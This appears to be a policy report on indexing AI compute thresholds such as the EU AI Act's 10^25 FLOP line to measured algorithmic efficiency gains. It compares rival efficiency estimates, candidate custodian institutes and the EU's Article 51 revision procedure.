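# Government AI safety institutes as custodians of the efficiency figures behind compute thresholds

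## What an official efficiency index would do and what its custodian needs

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in an AI law or government order. A developer who uses more than that amount to train a model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. But training methods keep improving, so a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today may take a third as many next year, which would put an equally capable model below a fixed threshold. One proposed remedy is to lower the threshold each year by an official figure for the improvement, much as some pensions are adjusted by an official price index. That figure needs a custodian, meaning a public body that compiles it, vouches for it and decides when to change the method behind it.

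### Training compute and why laws use it

To train a model, a developer runs a lot of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in that process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

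*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about 53,000 of them at full speed.

Real training runs never reach their chips' peak speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual share of peak speed achieved at 20% to 60% for language models. It describes two ways to count the compute used in training. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. Or it can multiply the number of parameters in use by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For Llama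 3.1 405B, which Meta described in 2024, the second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10^25 for a much more careful calculation.

Legislators use training compute mostly for practical reasons. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it, because it has to book and pay for the chips, so a regulator can learn about a model well before deployment. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The measure also has an empirical basis in scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities tend to improve too, though less smoothly. The first legal threshold of this kind appeared in a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked.

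Compute is still an imperfect proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, according to Heim and Koessler. They want thresholds to identify the models that deserve closer scrutiny, with safeguards based mostly on the results of that scrutiny.

### Why a fixed line slips

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It rises when researchers find better model designs or training procedures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes it from hardware price-performance, which is how much computation a dollar buys. Only algorithmic efficiency belongs in the index. Cheaper chips let more developers reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what model that much compute can train.

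Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early attempt to measure the gain. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score halves about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, the origin of the often-quoted "3× a year", but *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of up to 60×.

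A fixed compute threshold stops corresponding to a given level of capability as training becomes more efficient. A year after the rule is written, a developer can match an earlier 10^25 FLOP model with perhaps 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model falls below the threshold even if it has the capabilities that worried the drafters. The number of models above the threshold still rises, because developers use more computation every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has none above 10^25 FLOP for 2022 and four for 2023.

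### The indexed rule

An indexed threshold writes this drift into the law as a formula:

$$T_t = T_0 / g^t$$

*T*₀ is the threshold in the starting year, *t* is the number of years since then, and *g* is the certified yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. With a starting threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a gain of 3, the threshold after one year is 10^25 / 3, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

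A custodian would presumably certify a new figure every year, and the starting threshold would be divided by the product of all the yearly figures. For example, a threefold gain followed by a twofold gain would divide the starting threshold by 6. A mistake in any one year would therefore affect every later threshold until someone corrected it.

The rationale, from Heim and Koessler, is that a threshold that falls at the pace of efficiency gains continues to correspond to one level of capability. They also supply the main reservation, which is that the risk at that level may not stay constant. Defenders may gain more from a model than attackers do, society may get better at coping, and evaluators may learn that models of a certain level are fairly harmless. They therefore treat the efficiency gain as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. A legislator who puts *g* straight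 into the formula lowers the threshold as fast as their argument supports.

Erben and colleagues doubt that a threshold should track a fixed level of capability. They would use it to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models, and since the compute used to train such models grows four- to five-fold a year, their threshold would normally rise. That suits a regulator who wants to see what is coming next, but one who wants to watch every new model above a known level of capability has to lower the threshold over time. An index cannot settle which aim is right, but both regulators need the efficiency figure, because even Erben and colleagues concede that their scheme could fail if efficiency gains outpace the growth of training compute. They want regulators to look at evidence of those gains twice a year.

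A threshold can move automatically without a yearly index. A legislator could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This requires no efficiency figure, but Erben and colleagues point out that it may miss efficiency gains for that reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than the previous best. That is close to an index with no fixed schedule, and somebody would still have to decide whether the new model matched the old one's performance.

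### Who is bound when the figure moves

A change in the figure matters to developers whose models fall between the old threshold and the new one, and most of all to the firms just behind the leaders. In the example above, a company planning a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP has no threshold duties in the starting year and the full set a year later. Under the EU's AI Act, these include notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft or tampering. A company training at 10^26 FLOP is unaffected, except perhaps for its smaller models.

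Lowering the compute threshold also gives the regulator more files to read. If efficiency triples every year, the threshold would drop from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in about 25 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives an idea of how many models such a drop can bring in. For 2023, it counts 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Heim and Koessler worry that the newly covered developers would include start-ups and academics, for whom the duties are more burdensome.

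Lowering the threshold can wrongly capture old models. Suppose a developer trained a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in the starting year, using that year's methods, and the model correctly fell below the threshold. A year later the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 and the same model is above it, although its capabilities haven't changed. The lower threshold is right only for models that use the newer methods. Erben and colleagues anticipate this problem with any reduction and mention a development-date requirement as a fix. In an indexed rule, that could mean holding each model to the threshold in force when its developer trained it. Developers would also need some notice of changes, since a training run typically lasts two to six months and planning starts earlier.

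### Measuring, certifying and giving legal effect

The custodian's work comes down to three separate acts, and different bodies could perform them.

Measuring the gain requires research. Researchers either fit a trend to the training compute and test scores of many models, or retrain models with and without a particular innovation to see how much compute it saves (an ablation study). They have to decide what counts as the same capability, and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) shows that the measured gain can depend on the benchmark and performance level they choose. They also have to count compute the way the law does. The EU's Act includes computation spent on improving a model after its main training run, while Ho and colleagues studied only the main run, so their figure would not directly fit the EU's threshold.

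Certifying an efficiency figure means issuing it officially, so that a legal duty can depend on it. Certification adds a fixed method, a date of issue, a policy on revisions and somebody who answers for the number when a company challenges it in court. It adds no knowledge about efficiency itself. A research group can replace last year's estimate with a better one without changing anyone's obligations, but a certifying body has to be much more careful because a company may already have planned a training run around the old number.

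Giving the figure legal effect means changing the threshold itself. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds that move automatically by rule from fixed values that a regulator is responsible for updating, and they would let regulators step in even in the automatic case. The EU has a fixed value. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, in the version of 27 July 2026, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect technological developments, including algorithmic improvements. It does so by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block.

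This choice strongly affects how much pressure the custodian faces. If a legislature has enacted the formula, certifying a number changes the law, so anyone who dislikes the result has a strong reason to pressure the people who compile it. If a separate decision is required, the pressure shifts to whoever makes it, and they can also choose not to act.

Academics and non-profit groups currently publish most efficiency measurements, and no public body appears to certify them. A general web search on 4 December 2026 found no government efficiency index, though it could have missed an obscure one. The closest official publication is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025. It tracks what models can do over time, whereas an efficiency index would have to track how much computation they need to reach a given level of capability.

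### Three candidates and three tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government research organisation whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The US centre is part of the standards agency NIST and is industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and voluntary standards. It was known as CAISI from June 2025 and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

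Each candidate needs enough technical capacity, judged by the number of people who could do this work, their skills, their pay compared with what AI companies offer, their computing power and their access to developers' data. Skills need a closer look than headcount. The UK government's notice *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body, but testing what a finished model can do takes different skills from working out how little compute someone could have used to train it. Computing power matters because, according to Erben and colleagues, efficiency experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive; they ask whether the enforcement authorities could fund a few targeted ones. They also prefer permanent in-house experts to committees that meet occasionally.

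The custodian needs data on both parts of the ratio, capability and compute. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US centre assess their models before release. This helps with the capability data, but the compute data is in the developers' training records, and permission to test a model does not by itself give access to those.

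The second test is legal mandate, which means a duty to publish the figure, a power to obtain the information behind it and a power to change the threshold. Most of this can be checked in statutes and official task lists. A body with no duty to publish can stop publishing after an awkward year. One with no power to obtain information depends on what companies choose to share, and Erben and colleagues warn that companies may disclose strategically to move a threshold. The AI Office can compel companies to hand over information and carry out inspections, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). By contrast, the US centre's task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood on 24 November 2026, relies on voluntary agreements and mentions neither an efficiency measure nor a compute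 threshold.

Political insulation means the rules and habits that stop ministers, the White House or companies from altering, delaying or suppressing a figure. It can be judged by who appoints and removes the head, who sets the budget and for how long, who controls publication, and where the body sits in government. Edwards mentions that the US centre renegotiated earlier testing agreements to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary, which is ordinary conduct for an office inside a department but also shows how weak insulation looks from outside.

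Control of publication probably deserves the most attention. The AI Security Institute says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. That can be sensible for a research body, but it would disqualify the custodian of an index, who could hold a threshold still by withholding a figure, without falsifying anything. If the rule requires a certified figure before the threshold can move, a year without one leaves it unchanged, just as a certified gain of exactly 1 would.

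## How uncertain the efficiency figure is and what certifying it would take

Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 2× to 60×. Most of that spread comes from limited data and from researchers measuring different things under the same name. Very little comes from counting FLOP, which is already fairly accurate.

### Counting the compute in one model

An efficiency estimate needs the training compute of every model in the sample. A simple formula based on parameter count assumes six operations per parameter for each training token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that this formula differs by only about 6% from the detailed calculation, which allows for complications such as long training texts.

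The least certain input to the hardware-based count is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Meta trained the same model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed close to 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would take about 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP given by the formula. The developer can measure the share, but an outsider who has to guess it within the usual range of 20% to 60% could be wrong by a factor of up to three.

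Across 23 models for which both counts exist, the two differ by about 1.4× on average. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the counts stayed within 2× of each other even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They propose that developers report both.

Deciding which compute to count is harder than measuring it. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments and the compute another model uses to write reusable training data, although a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. A custodian can settle such questions by rule. An index still works if the undercount is steady, because it compares models with each other. But if developers move work into activities that nobody counts, the undercount grows and training looks more efficient than it is.

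### The rival estimates

The familiar estimate of a 3× efficiency gain per year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is now historical because their data stop in 2023. They started from a scaling law and treated each year's models as if they were larger and had seen more data than they really had. They call these adjusted quantities effective model size and effective data, and derive the efficiency gain from how fast they grow.

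In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with older and newer components. At small scale, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement in total, compared with the 22,000-fold that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. When they extrapolated their results to 2023 training budgets, they reached 3,360-fold, or about 2.1× a year.

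For more recent models, the most careful work is by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rarely last more than a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so a long series has to be stitched together from many of them. The paper does this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model receives a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected test result rises along an S-shaped curve as capability overtakes difficulty. The efficiency gain then follows from two relations:

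$$C = k \ln F + b \qquad\qquad g = e^{\Delta b / k}$$

*C* is the capability score, *F* is training compute and *k* is how much capability extra compute adds. The quality of the algorithms, *b*, is the part of the score that compute doesn't explain, and Δ*b* is its rise over a year. With Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, the yearly gain *g* is about 6.

The figure is uncertain because *k* is hard to estimate. Estimating it requires models of different sizes that share one training recipe, and the researchers had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The first Llama family gives a gain of 5× a year, Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Including the statistical error in each estimate widens the range to between 1× and 50×. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

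*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, uses a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. The capability levels come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute estimates come from Epoch AI. For 2023 to 2025, the median across levels is 16× a year and a weighted mean is close to 60×. The weights are the author's judgement, as is the overall forecast of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

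In the full version of the post, the underlying lines are unstable, with one level giving 2× a year and another about 30,000×. A critic in the comments first blamed two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew the point after the author reran the analysis without them and got a weighted mean of 44× and the same median. The critic still thought the method overestimates progress, but agreed that 3× is too low for what the method tries to measure.

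### What each rate does to a threshold

Put into the indexed rule, with a starting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the central estimates give these results:

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Threshold after one year (FLOP) | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Time until it falls to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 6.2 years |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
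| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 1.7 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted mean | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.1 years |

After two years, thresholds adjusted for efficiency gains of 3× and 60× a year differ by a factor of 400. An error in counting a model's compute is at most about twofold, and it doesn't compound.

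The last column matters because the EU already uses 10^23 FLOP as a threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat it as the indicative line above which a model that generates language, images or video from text counts as general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* allows for exceptions on both sides of the line. The heavier duties that come with the 10^25 threshold apply only to general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. At 16× or 60× a year, that threshold would fall below 10^23 within two years, and practically every general-purpose model would carry the heavier duties.

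That would be a lot of models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Such models can also be quite small. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. At 60×, the threshold after two years would be about a thirty-sixth of 10^23 FLOP.

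The lower line is itself not firmly settled. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows that the Commission's working paper had put it at 10^22 FLOP. The 16× threshold would still be above that level after two years. But the collision is a good reason to doubt that the fastest rates can continue down to small models. Erben and colleagues cite research in which reasoning across a broad range of tests improves markedly at about 1.6 billion parameters. If small models lack the capacity for some abilities, a rate measured on large models will overstate how far the compute needed for those abilities can fall.

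### Why the estimates differ

MIRI distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to the most advanced models. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the leaders' output, a technique called distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude models they know to be distilled, because the compute used in the final training run is only part of what went into them.

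A threshold meant to track a fixed capability needs the catch-up figure. Excluding distilled models makes sense for studying algorithms but less for regulation, because a distilled model that can help somebody build a weapon is as dangerous as one trained from scratch. Unfortunately, the catch-up figure also has the widest range.

MIRI's lines also follow record-holders. If the most efficient developer reaches a capability level with 10^24 FLOP, most other developers who use 10^24 FLOP will end up with a weaker model. A threshold that falls at the record-holders' pace therefore covers many weaker models along with the efficient one. The legislature could accept that, but the custodian has to say which pace it is certifying.

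The choice of capability level can shift the estimate in a predictable direction. In Epoch AI's earlier work on image classifiers, an easy target made algorithmic progress look small, and a hard one made it appear to explain nearly all of the improvement. In MIRI's data, the level just below the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, gives an estimate of 8.6× a year. That level may be the most relevant for the EU, because Erben and colleagues think the drafters probably chose 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models of their time. Dropping a single model from the data can move this estimate to anywhere between about 8× and 33×.

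A more basic problem is that the indexed rule applies one rate to every amount of compute, while efficiency gains appear to vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was about 8× at an easy target and 29× at a harder one that took more compute. Measured logarithmically, they attribute 88% of the gains they can account for to the move to the Transformer and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. The benefit of both changes grows with scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute, the whole decade's progress might amount to only 20×.

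Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had considered gains of this sort and left them out. In their tests, a model that relied on them predicted the data about as well as one with no algorithmic progress. Compute and algorithms improved together in their historical data, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues do separate them in experiments, but on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and they extrapolate from these to training runs about a million times larger than the smallest ones they fitted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown. It describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a threshold that fell at the rate measured on the largest models would cover small models that had hardly improved.

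Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate depends on the model chosen as the starting point. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but it doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because their advantage stays at 2×. An index that starts in the 2020s should take a Transformer as its base, which means that the largest gain in the historical record has already happened and shouldn't lower the threshold again. The study stops at innovations from 2023, so it is an open question whether newer methods depend on scale in the same way.

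Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the efficiency gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They report that most historical web datasets are within about 3× of one another in efficiency, though the makers of one newer dataset claim 10×. The cause of an improvement does not matter for a compute threshold, so the index should include data quality. A custodian that only retrained published model designs would miss gains from better data.

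Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, make the efficiency figure more uncertain still. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models was worth a tenfold increase in main-run training compute, at a much higher cost per answer. MIRI scores these models at their highest effort but doesn't count the compute used to answer, or most of the compute used after the main training run. For example, in MIRI's own check on two Chinese models, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to use because it writes many more tokens per answer.

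*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures that seem to agree: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3× based on the falling price of using models. These are a historical regression, an executive's impression and a price calculation, so their closeness is weak evidence for any of them. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

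### Staff, experiments, computing budget and data

Small teams did all this research. The *Rosetta Stone* paper has five authors, Gundlach's has seven, and one person wrote the MIRI post with substantial help from an AI model. A custodian would also have to repeat the work every year, keep clean records and defend the result against companies with a stake in it. It would need people to audit compute figures, run benchmarks, train experimental models and handle the statistics, plus some legal help. Fifteen specialists seems about right, but that is a guess based on these tasks, and no source gives a number. They would need hands-on experience training language models, and people with that experience are scarce and expensive to hire.

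A custodian would have to check the compute estimates carefully, because MIRI's method selects the model that used the least compute at each capability level, so one estimate that is too low can set the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200× a year, mostly because the compute estimates for a couple of models were wrong. The custodian would also have to test models itself under constant conditions, because some of the older scores in MIRI's data are estimates of unclear origin. AISI's published capability trends and the US centre's model comparisons show that governments can do this testing, but neither provides the compute figures needed to calculate efficiency.

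The experiments should start with *k*, since it causes so much of the uncertainty. A custodian could train its own families of models, each using one recipe at several sizes, and compare an old recipe with a new one. If each family had four models, at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, two families would take about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or nine weeks on a thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so the two families would cost around $1.6 million. Adding a model at 10^25 FLOP to each family would raise the total to about $15 million.

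These sums are the minimum because they leave out failed runs and the search for good training settings. Gundlach and colleagues found that this search can change the apparent gap between two methods, and they note that it becomes computationally infeasible for much larger models. Testing components one by one and multiplying the results is no substitute for testing them together. In their experiments, multiplying predicted a gain of 21.7×, but the combined changes delivered 7.9×. A government could afford one good comparison a year at 10^25 FLOP, but probably not a full programme at the scale of the largest commercial models.

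Even a generous budget covers only the recipes the custodian knows. The leading companies keep theirs secret, and MIRI had to leave out many of their models, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no reliable compute estimates for them. The author concedes that o1 might have replaced Grok 3 as the first model at its level, with less compute, which would have made that line less steep.

The custodian therefore needs developers to disclose the compute used in each phase of training, the number of active parameters and tokens, the make-up of the training data, and any use of other models' output. It also needs this information for models below the threshold, because they show how far the required compute has fallen. The best evidence may be the scaling experiments that developers run in the weeks before a large training run, which compare training recipes at a scale no public body is likely to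 match.

Independence is a reason for an institute to do some of this work in-house. Google DeepMind funded the *Rosetta Stone* research, and two of the paper's five authors work there. The code is public and nothing suggests that the funding affected the result, but a company that disliked a certified figure would bring up a competitor's involvement in the research.

### Whether so uncertain a figure can trigger duties

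A company that falls under new duties because a civil servant chose 16× over 6× has a fair complaint. The law would treat a research dispute as settled, and the effect of the choice would compound every year. The estimates differ by a factor of 400 after two years, so the usual reply that every regulation involves some uncertainty is weak.

But leaving the threshold unchanged also relies on an estimate, which is that efficiency does not improve at all. Only the bottom end of the *Rosetta Stone* range is compatible with that. Although the uncertainty is a good argument against certifying "6×", it is a poor argument for acting as if the figure were 1×. The rule could be softened in three ways that are meant to take this into account.

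The custodian could certify a range, and the legal threshold could be set using its lower end. With MIRI's interval of 2× to 200×, the threshold after two years would be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With the *Rosetta Stone* range of 1× to 50×, it would never fall. This is cautious, but a company that wants a high threshold would only have to withhold data or fund a rival estimate, because anything that widens the range slows the threshold's fall.

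A cap on the yearly step avoids that problem. If the law allows the threshold to fall by at most a factor of 2 a year, then estimated yearly gains of 3×, 6×, 16× and 60× all lead to the same threshold of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. Instead of choosing between them, the custodian only has to certify that the gain was at least twofold. Critics will be mostly right to say that the legislature has then picked the rate itself. The custodian's remaining job is to stop the fall in any year when the evidence doesn't support it. It could perform that role, though the role is smaller than the one its supporters have in mind.

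Averaging the figure over several years reduces the effect of errors. If a database error turned one year's figure from 3× into 60×, a three-year geometric mean would be about 8×. Averaging also guards against overreacting to apparent changes of pace. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. Averaging doesn't help if the estimates measure the wrong thing, though, since the average of three years of catch-up estimates is still a catch-up estimate. It also delays the response to a real jump, such as the arrival of reasoning models, which is when a fixed threshold fails fastest.

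A cap combined with a certified minimum looks like the most defensible version. The evidence for a minimum of 2× a year is decent but not conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1× for the years to 2023. They also cite a critique that might reduce the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of ten, which would still leave about 2× a year. Both figures concern large training runs and a period that includes the switch to the Transformer, so they can't establish the rate for the years since. The newer estimates are higher but less stable.

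The custodian could test its method in public, as MIRI did. In its post, MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, using only about 1.9 × 10^23. Its 80% interval ran from half the original compute to a two-hundredth of it. If the custodian published such forecasts for a few years on a fixed set of benchmarks, it would learn how far to trust its figures before any company's duties depended on them.

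## The European Commission's duty to revise its 10^25 FLOP threshold

The EU's AI Act does not require the Commission to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, and a study written for the Commission's research service recommends raising it tenfold.

### What Article 51 requires

Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class, which carries heavier duties, if the model has "high-impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having them. The Commission can also place a model in the class by individual decision, whatever its training compute.

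Under paragraph 3, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The paragraph gives two examples of relevant developments, algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but better hardware is a reason to raise it if the regulator wants to keep the number of covered models manageable.

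The term "state of the art" is no clearer. Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If that means today's most advanced models, the standard rises whenever a leading company releases a better one, and a model on a par with the original GPT-4 no longer meets it. Indexing the threshold downward instead holds a past level of capability fixed, which fits the definition only if "most advanced" refers to the models of 2024, when the Act entered into force. The recital describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that should change over time, but does not specify whether it should rise or fall.

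The word "shall" in Article 51 makes revision a duty, while "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when the duty applies. The EU's General Court enforced a similar duty in 2015, when it ruled in a case brought by Sweden that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. That duty had a deadline, however, and Article 51 sets none, so a government that sued over the compute threshold would have to prove that a revision had become necessary. An official efficiency figure would be useful evidence, so it could put pressure on the Commission even without a legal link to the threshold.

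Article 51 gives the power to amend the threshold to the Commission and doesn't mention the AI Office. According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, references to the AI Office elsewhere in the Act count as references to the Commission. Under Recital 111, the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society about the threshold. Its staff could compile an efficiency figure and draft an amendment, but only the Commission, which is headed by political appointees, can adopt it.

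### How a revision becomes law

The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure for delegated acts, as amended in July 2026. Suppose AI Office staff conclude in January 2027 that the threshold should be 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by each member state, though it doesn't have to follow their advice. It then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet.

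The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object after the Commission notifies them of a delegated act changing the threshold, and either can extend that period by three months. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object. Either can block the act, but neither can amend it to set a different threshold. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so two large countries could not block a new threshold by themselves.

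Once in force, a lower threshold would apply to old models as well as new ones. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition in Article 51, which has no exemption for existing models. The Commission would have to write one into the delegated act, and it's not certain that its power to amend thresholds lets it do so.

Even if a revision goes smoothly, it takes a few months of preparation and three to six months of scrutiny, so the efficiency figure behind a new threshold could easily be six months old when the threshold takes effect. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7 in six months, and at 16× a year it falls by a factor of 4. The procedure is fast enough for yearly revisions but too slow to correct the threshold quickly after an unexpected change in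 efficiency.

The Commission's power to revise the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends, so the first deadline for objecting is around the beginning of May 2029. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the period ends. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force remain valid.

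### Whether the Commission could adopt a formula

The revisions discussed so far would replace one number with another. To index the threshold, the Commission would have to replace 10^25 with a formula that updates the threshold with each new efficiency figure.

The Commission's power rests on Article 290, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173* records. That article allows the legislature to delegate only the non-essential elements of a law, and EU courts treat an element as essential if it requires a political choice that belongs to the legislature. The Commission seems free to change the threshold's value, because Parliament and the Council deliberately delegated that decision to it. Indexing the threshold with a formula looks much more like a political choice, because it commits the EU to tracking a fixed level of capability rather than the most advanced models. A supporter of indexing can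 argue that a formula is just another way to state the value, and that it responds to a development the Act mentions.

Parliament and the Council would have one chance to object to the formula but could not object to the thresholds it later produced. Revoking the Commission's power later would not help, since the formula would remain in force and keep lowering the threshold. To stop it, they would need a new law, which normally only the Commission can propose. An automatic rule is also hard to reconcile with the words "when necessary", because it would change the threshold without anyone deciding that a change was needed.

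It also matters who compiles the figure. If the AI Office compiled it, the Commission would be amending the Act by publishing a statistic, without consulting national experts. An outside body that compiled it would in effect exercise a power that the Act gives to the Commission. EU courts have long restricted the transfer of discretionary powers to outside bodies, and a choice between 3× and 16× is hard to describe as purely technical.

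A schedule of fixed numbers would avoid most of these problems. In a single act, the Commission could set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP for 2027, 5 × 10^24 for 2028 and 2.5 × 10^24 for 2029, halving it each year, the most the twofold yearly cap allows. Parliament and the Council would see every number before deciding whether to object. But the Commission would need another delegated act to cancel a step that the evidence no longer supported. The legally safest option is an ordinary delegated act each year, with a certified efficiency figure as its main evidence. If the threshold instead followed a formula tied to a live index, the first company brought into scope would probably challenge it in court.

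### Individual decisions and the scientific panel

The threshold creates only a presumption, so the Commission can exempt a model above it or include one below it. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue, when notifying the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. This process could work for a few unusual models, but it would work less well if a lower threshold brought in a hundred older ones, since their developers could hardly all claim to be exceptions.

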